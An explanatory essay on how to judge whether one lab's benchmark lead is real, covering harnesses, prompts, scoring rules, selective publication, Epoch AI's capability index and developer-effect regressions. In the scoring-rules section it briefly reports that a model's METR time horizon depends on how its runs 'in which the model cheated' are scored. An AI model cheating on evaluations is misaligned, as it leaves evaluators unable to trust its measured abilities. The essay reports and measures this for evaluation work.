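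Running every model in both the common harness and its own lab's harness answers most of the objection. If Lab A's model leads in both, the lead probably isn't due to a handicap in the common harness or to better software at Lab A. If it scores 62% to Lab B's 50% in the common harness, but the two score 71% and 70% in their own, then Lab A's model copes better with a minimal interface, and customers of the two labs would hardly notice a difference. If Lab A leads only when each lab uses its own harness, the lead comes from the combination of model and software. Rivals might then close it by improving their software, without training a new model.

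This check only works when the rivals have both scores too. At Astra's launch, ARC Prize said it would report scores for both harnesses from then on and label each one.

Later scores suggest that Astra was early to reach a level that other developers have since reached. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. In November, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table gives one score per model without naming the harness, but Astra scored this high only with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores are best compared with its 99.9% under that condition. They don't show whether Google and Anthropic have matched Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness. Scores this close to 100% also can't show which developer is ahead.

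Most other models in the table score far lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. That would help explain why two memory settings could change a score so much, because a model that can remember what it has learned may go from not understanding a game to finishing it.

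### Prompts and decoding settings

A harness also includes smaller choices that evaluators often don't report. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether these choices can change which model scores best. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi) on five safety-related benchmarks, using the same sample of just under 300 items per benchmark in every run.

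They varied four things:

- the prompt, with four templates;
- the decoding setting, with three levels of randomness;
- the number of worked examples in the prompt: none, three or five;
- the scoring method, which either reads the answer from the model's text or compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers.

Not every combination is possible, which left 48 configurations on four of the benchmarks and 12 on the fifth. For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each came out ahead:

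$$\rho_{flip} = \frac{\min(N_+,\,N_-)}{|C|}$$

N₊ is the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, N₋ is the number in which the second does, and |C| is the total. If an evaluator tried 20 configurations and Lab B's model beat Lab A's in three of them, the rate would be 0.15. A rate of zero means no configuration reverses the order, and the maximum is 0.5.

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, all six possible orders of the three models appeared. Five still appeared when Li and colleagues left out the less standard settings. An evaluator who favoured any one of the three could have ranked it first using only the more standard settings.

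Even the choice of software package can change a model's score. Li and colleagues ran one Qwen model through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. However, the packages were measuring slightly different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compared the probabilities of whole answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

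These results show that a ranking from a single configuration is weak evidence when models are close. They don't imply that a change of prompt would reverse Lab A's lead. Li and colleagues compared three small models of similar size, which they compressed to run on consumer hardware. They also counted every reversal, however narrow the margin, and nearly equal models swap places easily. For Lab A, it would be worth trying a handful of reasonable prompts and reporting the gap under each.

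### Scoring rules and budgets

Scoring rules can change a result just as much. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

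An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Relabelling a few runs can move the horizon a long way, because the horizon is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%, and tests have few very long tasks. A rival that never cheated would have the same horizon under all three rules. If that horizon were 20 hours, the rival would be ahead of Sol when Sol's cheating runs count as failures and behind it under the other two rules.

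The budget has a similar effect. On FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test named after Paul Erdős, AI solved two problems on a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries, if the tries are independent. The total across all attempts better shows what AI can now do at all, but comparing developers requires a fixed budget, because otherwise the lab with the most attempts will tend to win. The token limits in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests raise the same problem.

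### Which results get published

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. It also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In the paper's experiments, training on Arena data improved performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

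LMArena, which operated the leaderboard, disputed the study's accuracy. It said it invited every developer to submit models for testing, and that the process wasn't unfair to the rest just because one developer chose to submit more. That is a reasonable answer about access, but the best of 27 scores will be too high on average even if every lab is free to test 27 variants.

Suppose Lab A had tried 27 equally good variants on the 200 tasks, with results correlated at 0.5. The best would score about 5 points above its true rate on average, which is a large part of a 12-point lead. Running the chosen variant on new tasks would remove that luck. It wouldn't remove a real advantage that Lab A gained by selecting for this benchmark's tasks, which might be absent on any other benchmark.

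## Does the strength carry over to other benchmarks?

Lab A's lead could hold up across reruns, new prompts and a common harness and still be confined to this one benchmark. To find out, an evaluator has to look at the model's scores on other benchmarks, but the raw scores are hard to interpret. A 70% on an easy test may be less impressive than a 20% on a hard one, and few models have been run on the same set of tests. The ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The same calculation gives an expected score for any model on any benchmark in the index.

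### How the index predicts a score

The method comes from Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded. It uses the capability C, difficulty D and slope α from the sum of terms for a benchmark score. On their own, they give an expected score of

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, so scores climb quickly once models are good enough.

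Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers in three steps:

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so they had about a fifth of it.
2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. A standard fitting routine then adjusted them all to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on large values.
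3. They fixed the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.97. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. One unit on the original scale equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which version of Sonnet Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch AI now estimates the same quantities for the live index with Bayesian methods, which carry the uncertainty through to the results.

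Suppose that the 200-task benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, and that Lab A's model has a capability of 2.55, judging by its other scores. (These numbers are invented.) The model's expected score is σ(2 × 0.05) = σ(0.1), or 52.5%. It scored 62%, so its residual (actual minus expected score) is 9.5 points. If Lab B's model has a capability of 2.5, its expected score is 50%, which is what it scored. General capability then explains about 2.5 points of Lab A's 12-point lead, and the other 9.5 need another explanation.

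If Lab A's model had a capability of 2.75, its expected score would be 62% and it would have no residual, so the lead would mean that Lab A has the better model. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, Lab A would be between five and six months ahead. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a capability of 2.62 would be enough to produce the same score, and Lab A would be less than three months ahead. The capability lead behind a 12-point gap therefore depends on the benchmark's slope.

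Lab A's residual of 9.5 points is about average for this method. The logistic model's mean squared error was 0.0098 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true here, about one score in six will beat its prediction by at least as much as Lab A's did. The model also fits better on benchmarks with more scores. It explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. It makes more sense to compare Lab A's residual with other models' residuals on the same benchmark. If twenty other models all lie within 4 points of their predictions, a residual of 9.5 is unusual.

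### What Claude's and Gemini's residuals show

Ho and colleagues' best examples of specialisation are the GeoBench residuals described earlier, where Claude and Gemini models' scores differed from predictions in opposite directions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

The fitting routine produces some of this pattern automatically. It sets each model's capability to roughly balance the scores above and below prediction, so a model that does unexpectedly well on one benchmark will tend to fall short on others. But the balancing doesn't determine which benchmarks those are. It is therefore better evidence of specialisation when several models from one developer fall short on the same benchmark than when one model has a mix of high and low scores.

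Epoch AI has since calculated separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one field. In its example, a model has an index of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Its mathematics scores are what we would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but it does less well on other tests.

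Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares these indices for Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude have scored higher in software than expected from their general index, and recent models still do. The shortfall in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within 1 point of their general index there. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 1 point corresponds to less than a month of progress.

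The strength in software therefore appears to be shared across Anthropic's models and to have lasted, while the weakness in mathematics may have been temporary. The comparison probably understates both, because the general index includes the software and mathematics benchmarks. For example, Claude's good software scores raise its general index, which narrows the gap between them.

### How much benchmarks agree

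Software and mathematics are broad fields, so Lab A's strength might extend to some similar tests but not all. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, and compared their rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so a shared subject adds only a little agreement. The figures are swapped in one passage on Epoch AI's page, but the summary and conclusion both support the order given here.

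The gap between weak and strong models inflates both figures, especially for benchmarks that cover many years. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, which makes individual correlations very uncertain.

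The choice of benchmarks also affects whether a model looks like a specialist. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If Lab A's model is unusually good at coding and half the benchmarks in the index test coding, the model will have a high estimated capability and small coding residuals. With fewer coding benchmarks, it would look like a specialist.

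Developers can also train for the benchmarks that people watch. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared two sets of recent benchmarks: 9 on which at least one of eight developers had published a score, and 10 on which none had. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first set, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22. This is some reassurance about the index as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any single score. Developers can publish scores on benchmarks they didn't train for, and the average would barely change if one lab had trained hard for one test.

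### A second component that ranks Claude highest

The index is built on the assumption that one number describes a model. The principal component analysis behind the "Claudiness" essay can show whether a second number would help. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, taking each model's best score across its reasoning settings. The method requires a complete table, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. It then compared each component with those found in random data of the same shape.

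The first component, the general capability factor, was far larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The first component is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores, because the 12 benchmarks with most of the weight are weighted similarly, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

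The second component, called "Claudiness", gives its largest weight (0.42) to The Agent Company, which tests agents on workplace tasks. The five Claude models are at one end of the component, and five OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini) are at the other. The component therefore reflects a strength in agentic work, but it doesn't directly confirm Claude's positive residual on SWE-bench Verified, because that benchmark isn't among its main weights.

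There are three reasons to be cautious about this component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, filling in missing scores from similar models may make the family look more uniform than it is. Five closely related models are also much weaker evidence than five unrelated ones. And a colleague connected the component with Claude only after looking at it. Epoch AI's separate software and mathematics indices are more convincing on this point because they compare fields defined in advance.

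### Why one number predicts so much

The general factor could reflect one underlying ability (the essay's "deep" world) or separate abilities that improve together only because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one (the "contingent" world).

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else, which fits the contingent view. The deep view better fits early large language models, which learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

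Finished models' scores on different benchmarks would be correlated whether developers improved a single underlying ability (the deep world) or paid to improve everything at once (the contingent world), so the correlations don't show which happened. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should follow it much more closely in the deep world than in the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what the developers trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

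Claude's gap in mathematics may have narrowed because Anthropic invested in mathematics or because improvements elsewhere carried over. To tell which, we would need to know what Anthropic changed between models.

In a deep world, a model that is ordinary elsewhere shouldn't be far ahead on one test, so if Lab A's model has a large residual, we should first suspect a favourable harness or leaked tasks. In a contingent world, the residual may just mean that Lab A spent more on that kind of task.

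### Is the general factor just model size?

Bigger models tend to do better on most tests, so the general factor may largely measure size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns argues that the factor is a stand-in for size.

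In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, several capabilities depend on model size, and scores depend on those capabilities through a logistic curve. Each set of tasks also has its own error term. Under this model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and common sense, and the third as keeping track of changes over several steps.

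The change from straight lines to logistic curves seems to have removed the dominant factor, and the size term probably didn't, because Kearns also fitted the logistic version without size and found almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve the statistics that balance fit against complexity. But when Kearns removed the effect of size from each set of scores, the average correlation between tasks only fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement remains after accounting for size.

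Kearns then tested how well the models predict unfamiliar tasks. He left out each set of tasks in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

His model did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Pairing the published errors by task is the fairer comparison, and it lowers the p-value to about 0.18. Nearly 70% of the average improvement comes from one set of tasks about the order of events. The clearest result is that capabilities estimated from other tasks predict a missing score much better than size does.

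This is encouraging for residual analysis, which doesn't depend on why a model's general capability is high. If Lab A's model leads because it is bigger, its other scores should be higher too, and the residual on the 200 tasks should be small. But the thesis covers only multiple-choice puzzles and open models. Developers of closed models often don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't easily repeat its analysis on frontier models.

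### Does training for one coding test help with others?

More direct evidence comes from training a model for one kind of task and testing it on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, an August 2026 paper from researchers mostly at the software company JetBrains, reports such tests for seven publicly released coding models. Other groups made these models by further training an open Qwen model on records of agents fixing software bugs, as in SWE-bench. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model probably has.

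The researchers built three new tests, each with 359 items, from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one test, a model had to write a missing method (a small unit of code) from its description. In another it had to complete a half-written method, and in the third it had to repair a broken one. The researchers also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. If the extra training had improved general coding ability, it should have helped at least on the Django tests, which come from a familiar codebase.

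The table shows each model's change in percentage points from the model it started as. The SWE-bench changes use scores from the original developers' reports.

| Further-trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
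| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests there were 18 declines and 10 gains, and four of the seven models got worse on most of them (five according to the paper's text, but four in its table). With one attempt per item, changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. Even so, six of the seven models improved slightly at writing methods, so a little of the improvement may have transferred to that task. Six of the seven got worse at completing methods, and six got worse at repairing them.

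The researchers also trained two Qwen models on each of the Django tasks separately. All six models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on. On the other tests, they improved in 5 comparisons and got worse in 13.

The researchers traced failures on items that the original models had solved and the further-trained ones had not. Formatting caused 47% of these failures, either because the test software couldn't parse the answer or because the indentation was wrong. The other 53% were real mistakes in the code. SWE-agent-LM-7B, which had the worst results, often wrapped its answers in markup meant for an agent harness.

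The extra training helped a lot inside such a harness. Given ten steps to write a missing method, SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 9% for the model it was trained from. Without the harness, the two scored 67% and 64%. Much of what the model had learned was evidently how to work as an agent in that harness, which is a real skill but different from being better at code in general.

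All this fits the contingent world better than the deep one, but it is limited evidence about a frontier lab. Large developers train on much broader data, and a narrow round of extra training can damage a small model's other abilities. According to the paper itself, improvements in general-purpose models usually appear across many benchmarks, including ones unrelated to coding.

Its results for leading commercial models do show that a lead can depend on the exact task. On the Django tests, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were within 4 points of one another at writing methods and within 2 at completing them. At repairing methods, GPT-5 scored 80% and Claude Opus 4.5 78%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored only 61%. An evaluator who ran only the repair test could mistake the 19-point gap between OpenAI and Google for a general difference in coding ability, even though it nearly disappeared on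 the other two tasks from the same codebase.

### How to check Lab A's result

An evaluator can combine the index with new tests of this kind:

1. Estimate the capability of Lab A's model from its other benchmarks, leaving out the 200 tasks and anything very similar. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for its index. With only four, including the surprising one would raise the estimated capability from 2.55 to about 2.60 and shrink the residual from 9.5 points to about 7.
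2. Estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from other developers' models, then calculate the expected score and its uncertainty. If the standard error on Lab A's capability is 0.1, the prediction is uncertain by about 5 points. Adding the 3.4-point sampling error on the 62% gives a total of about 6, so a residual of 9.5 is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.
3. Compare the residual with those of rival models on the same benchmark, and with those of Lab A's older and smaller models. Regressions with a term for each developer make the second comparison more systematic.
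4. Test all four labs' models on unfamiliar tasks that need the same skill. Start with new tasks in the original format, then change the format, and then move to a neighbouring skill.

If the benchmark consists of bug fixes, for example, the evaluator could first test the model on new bugs from private repositories, then give it a broken file without an agent harness, and finally ask it to write new code for the same repositories. A lead that disappears at the second stage probably comes from the harness or the format, while one that disappears only at the third is a strength in fixing bugs. If Lab A is still well ahead at writing new code, its advantage covers a wider range of coding than the original benchmark tested.

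These tests need enough tasks to distinguish the likely outcomes. General capability alone would give Lab A a lead of about 2.5 points over Lab B on tasks of similar difficulty. If the strength is real and carries over fully, the expected lead is about 8 points after allowing for selection. With 200 new tasks and a paired standard error of 3.5 points, these two leads are only 1.6 standard errors apart. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 320 tasks at each stage.

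Even newly written tasks may be of a type that one lab has trained its models on more than the others have. The train-before-test method would reduce that advantage, but it requires permission to train the labs' models.

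## How much of the difference between scores comes from the developer?

Lab A's model beat its expected score by 9.5 points, which could reflect a strength of Lab A or a quirk of one model. A regression with developer effects separates the two by using many models from each developer. Mertens and colleagues fitted one to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

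$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model *i*'s score, corrected for random guessing. Its training compute, $c_i$, is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The term $\delta_t$ has one value for each of three release periods, so it captures progress shared across the field. The developer effect, $\nu_j$, has a separate value for each of ten major developers and for groups of other developers, with the effect for small developers set to zero. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

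The estimated slope $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds about 0.79 to the log-odds. A developer effect also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and dividing it by the slope shows how much extra compute would have done the same:

$$M = 10^{\,\nu_j/\beta_c}$$

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 means that a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model from the same period, though the effect is small enough to be due to chance. By the same conversion, shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. If Lab A's benchmark had the same slope as MMLU-Pro, Lab A's lead of 0.49 in log-odds over Lab B would be equivalent to using about 4.2 times as much training compute.

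### Why the developer's share ranges from 14% to 34%

Mertens and colleagues then divided the variation in scores among these causes with a Shapley decomposition. This method adds the causes to the regression in every possible order and credits each one with its average contribution.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, shared progress for about 7% and the developer for 13.7%. The other 47.4% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the model-specific share falls to 36.3%. That leaves about 19% for shared progress and the developer together. Since shared progress accounts for at least 3% in every sample, the developer's share here can't be much above 16%.

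Mertens and colleagues give the developer's share as 14–18% in their introduction and 14–34% in their results. The first range roughly matches the two broad samples. The 34% must come from one of two smaller samples, which they made by splitting the 122 models at the median training compute. The model-specific share is 38.6% for the models above the median and 31.7% for those below it.

Splitting the models by compute leaves less variation in compute, so other causes account for a larger share of the remaining variation in scores. Small samples also inflate the share attributed to developers. Even if scores were pure noise, nine developer terms fitted to 61 models would explain about 15% of the variation on average, whereas a dozen fitted to 809 would explain about 1.5%. Chance probably contributes somewhat more than that in the full sample, because many of its models are adaptations of the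 same base models, but 14% is still a safer estimate than 34%.

### What compute explains at the frontier

The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They added up the estimated terms behind each score, and compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

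From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, training compute rose about 5,000-fold. That increase adds 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the whole gain of 2.5. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the developer adds 0.3. The model-specific term subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

This is strong evidence that compute drove the improvement over those two years, but we can't infer much from it about a gap between labs on a single day. The training compute for Labs A to D's current models probably differs by much less than a factor of 5,000, so compute may explain a much smaller part of the 12 points.

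GPT-4.5's training compute is also an outside estimate, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues left out the models that depend on that source, the best late model was DeepSeek V3 at 73.2%. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8, or roughly four-fifths. (The paper prints the gain as 2.5, apparently carried over from GPT-4.5.)

### One model or its developer?

Models from the same company vary a great deal. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile performs as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times the compute, a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. If the residuals follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.50, almost exactly the size of Lab A's lead over Lab B. Two models from one company with equal compute would then differ by at least as much as that lead about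 half the time.

So a surprising score is more likely to be due to the individual model than to its developer. In the full sample, the developer accounts for 13.7% of the variation and the individual model for 47.4%, so we should expect about 22% of an unexplained lead, or 13.7/(13.7 + 47.4), to come from the developer. If Labs A and B used equal compute and we knew nothing else, we would expect Lab A's next model to lead by about 3 points. Using the figures for the major developers alone, we would expect a lead nearer 4 points.

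Comparing the outlier with Lab A's other models is therefore a useful check, but a few models aren't enough to establish a difference between developers. With a standard deviation of 0.50 per model, it would take about eight separately trained models from each lab to put a developer difference of 0.49 two standard errors from zero, and few labs release that many in a generation.

Sibling models are also not always separate evidence, because a developer may train one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses this practice, called distillation, and treats OpenAI's "mini" models as products of it. If Lab A distilled its small model from the outlier, the small model may have inherited the outlier's strength. An older model or one from a separate training run is a better test.

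The regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If a company found a better training method in 2024, its later models would have positive remainders and its earlier ones negative remainders. The regression would then count the company's improvement as model-specific variation. Errors in the compute estimates also end up in the remainders. The 41-fold spread is therefore probably too high as a measure of how much the models of one generation differ.

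### What a developer effect contains

Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, which gives a multiplier of 60.5. Taken literally, this multiplier means a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to reach the same MMLU-Pro score.

The multiplier depends heavily on the slope, which is 1.096 among the major developers' smaller models and 0.467 among their larger ones. Dividing the same 1.407 by these slopes gives multipliers of about 19 and about 1,000. Nvidia has the largest developer effect in the full sample, but in the regression on larger models every other major developer is at least 2.0 ahead of it in log-odds. That would be a multiplier of more than 20,000, which is not credible and probably means that the sample of larger models includes very few from Nvidia.

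*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a compute multiplier assumes an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale, and that the data for testing this are weak. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It cites an account of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 in which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 from changes whose benefit does not. A multiplier estimated from small models may therefore not apply to a frontier model.

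Even a correct multiplier would not show where the advantage came from. The formula for compute counts only the model's own parameters and training tokens, so it leaves out the compute used for any stronger model that supplied training data. It also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, which included MiniMax and Z.ai. Some of the advantage that looks like proprietary technique may therefore come from compute that the regression doesn't count.

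Because it uses only one benchmark, the regression also can't distinguish better training methods from preparation for MMLU-Pro-style questions. Either or both could explain Microsoft's score of 60.5.

The mathematics results raise the same doubt. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition-style problems. The spread between models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold in the original analysis, and the gain from shared progress was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold. Developer effects also played a somewhat larger part in the growth of scores. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

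Distillation can produce the same pattern. Epoch AI studied versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Distillation saved several times the pre-training compute when judged by GPQA Diamond's science questions, but several orders of magnitude when judged by MATH. Epoch AI calls this difference suspicious and warns against relying on specific benchmarks. A regression on MATH alone would make the developer of such models look far more efficient than a regression on GPQA would.

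### Adding more benchmarks

Comparing scores on several benchmarks can separate a developer's general advantage from an advantage specific to one test. Suppose Labs A and B score 62% and 50% on one benchmark and 60% and 48% on another. Lab A is 12 points ahead on both, so the difference comes from the labs. If Lab A had instead scored 48% on the second benchmark and Lab B 60%, their averages would be equal, and the whole difference on each benchmark would come from how well each lab does on that particular test.

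Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this reasoning to many sources of variation at once. Classical test theory has a single error term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory splits the error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions. Each source is called a "facet". The analysis treats a facet's effects as random draws and estimates their variance. With developers as a facet, it measures how much developers differ in general rather than how good each one is.

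In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues used this method to divide the variance in the scores of about 4,000 open models among four facets: the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture (a model's family and generation) and the deployment type (whether it is a chat model, for example). They also estimated the interactions between facets. The first column of figures below gives the shares they found. The second leaves out the benchmark's share, because two developers compared on the same benchmark face the same difficulty.

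| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share without benchmark difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 15% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 7% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 3% |
| Contributor-by-benchmark interaction | 3.7% | 7% |
| Other interactions | 23.6% | 41% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | 26% |

Excluding benchmark difficulty raises the contributor's share from 8.6% to about 15%, close to the 13.7% that Mertens and colleagues found for developers on one benchmark. The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental, since the two studies define the groups differently. Their data also overlap, because both use the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

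A study with only one benchmark can't separate the contributor's own effect from the contributor-by-benchmark interaction. Together they account for 12.3% of the variance, of which the interaction makes up 3.7 percentage points. So about 30% of the contributor effect measured in such a study would be specific to the benchmark, or about a quarter when Hardy and colleagues allowed for model size. This is the best available hint of how much of a developer effect on MMLU-Pro might be absent from other tests, though contributors are a different kind of group from developers.

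The contributor's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3% to 13% in a Bayesian version of the analysis. The share rises to 14% to 16% in simpler models without interactions, presumably because the contributor term absorbs some of the variation due to the interactions. When Hardy and colleagues instead estimated underlying abilities and allowed for model size and deployment type, contributors accounted for only 3.0% of the variance.

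### Contributors are not frontier developers

*AI Cartography* groups models by the Hugging Face account that uploaded them, and then by whether the model and its base model are still available. The 714 accounts averaged about six models each. If a hobbyist adapts one of Meta's Llama models and uploads it, the hobbyist counts as the contributor, and most of Meta's influence is counted under architecture. The 8.6% therefore leaves out part of what a developer such as Meta contributes, and it includes differences between hobbyists that have nothing to do with frontier labs.

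Applying the method to frontier models directly is difficult because there are so few of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did so with five models and calculated a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects stable differences between them:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{true}}{\sigma^2_{true}+\sigma^2_{error}}$$

The coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The paper projects that doubling the harnesses to eight and tripling the benchmarks to 12 would raise it only to 0.51. The low figure may partly reflect the choice of safety tests, but five models are too few to estimate the coefficient precisely, and far too few to divide the variance further between developers and their individual models.

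### The closed models of late 2026

Neither study can show how much of the difference between today's leading models comes from their developers. Both use models from March 2025 or earlier. *AI Cartography* includes no closed models, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. Their estimates for closed developers are also very imprecise. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to about 550, even if we treat the slope as exactly known. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant either.

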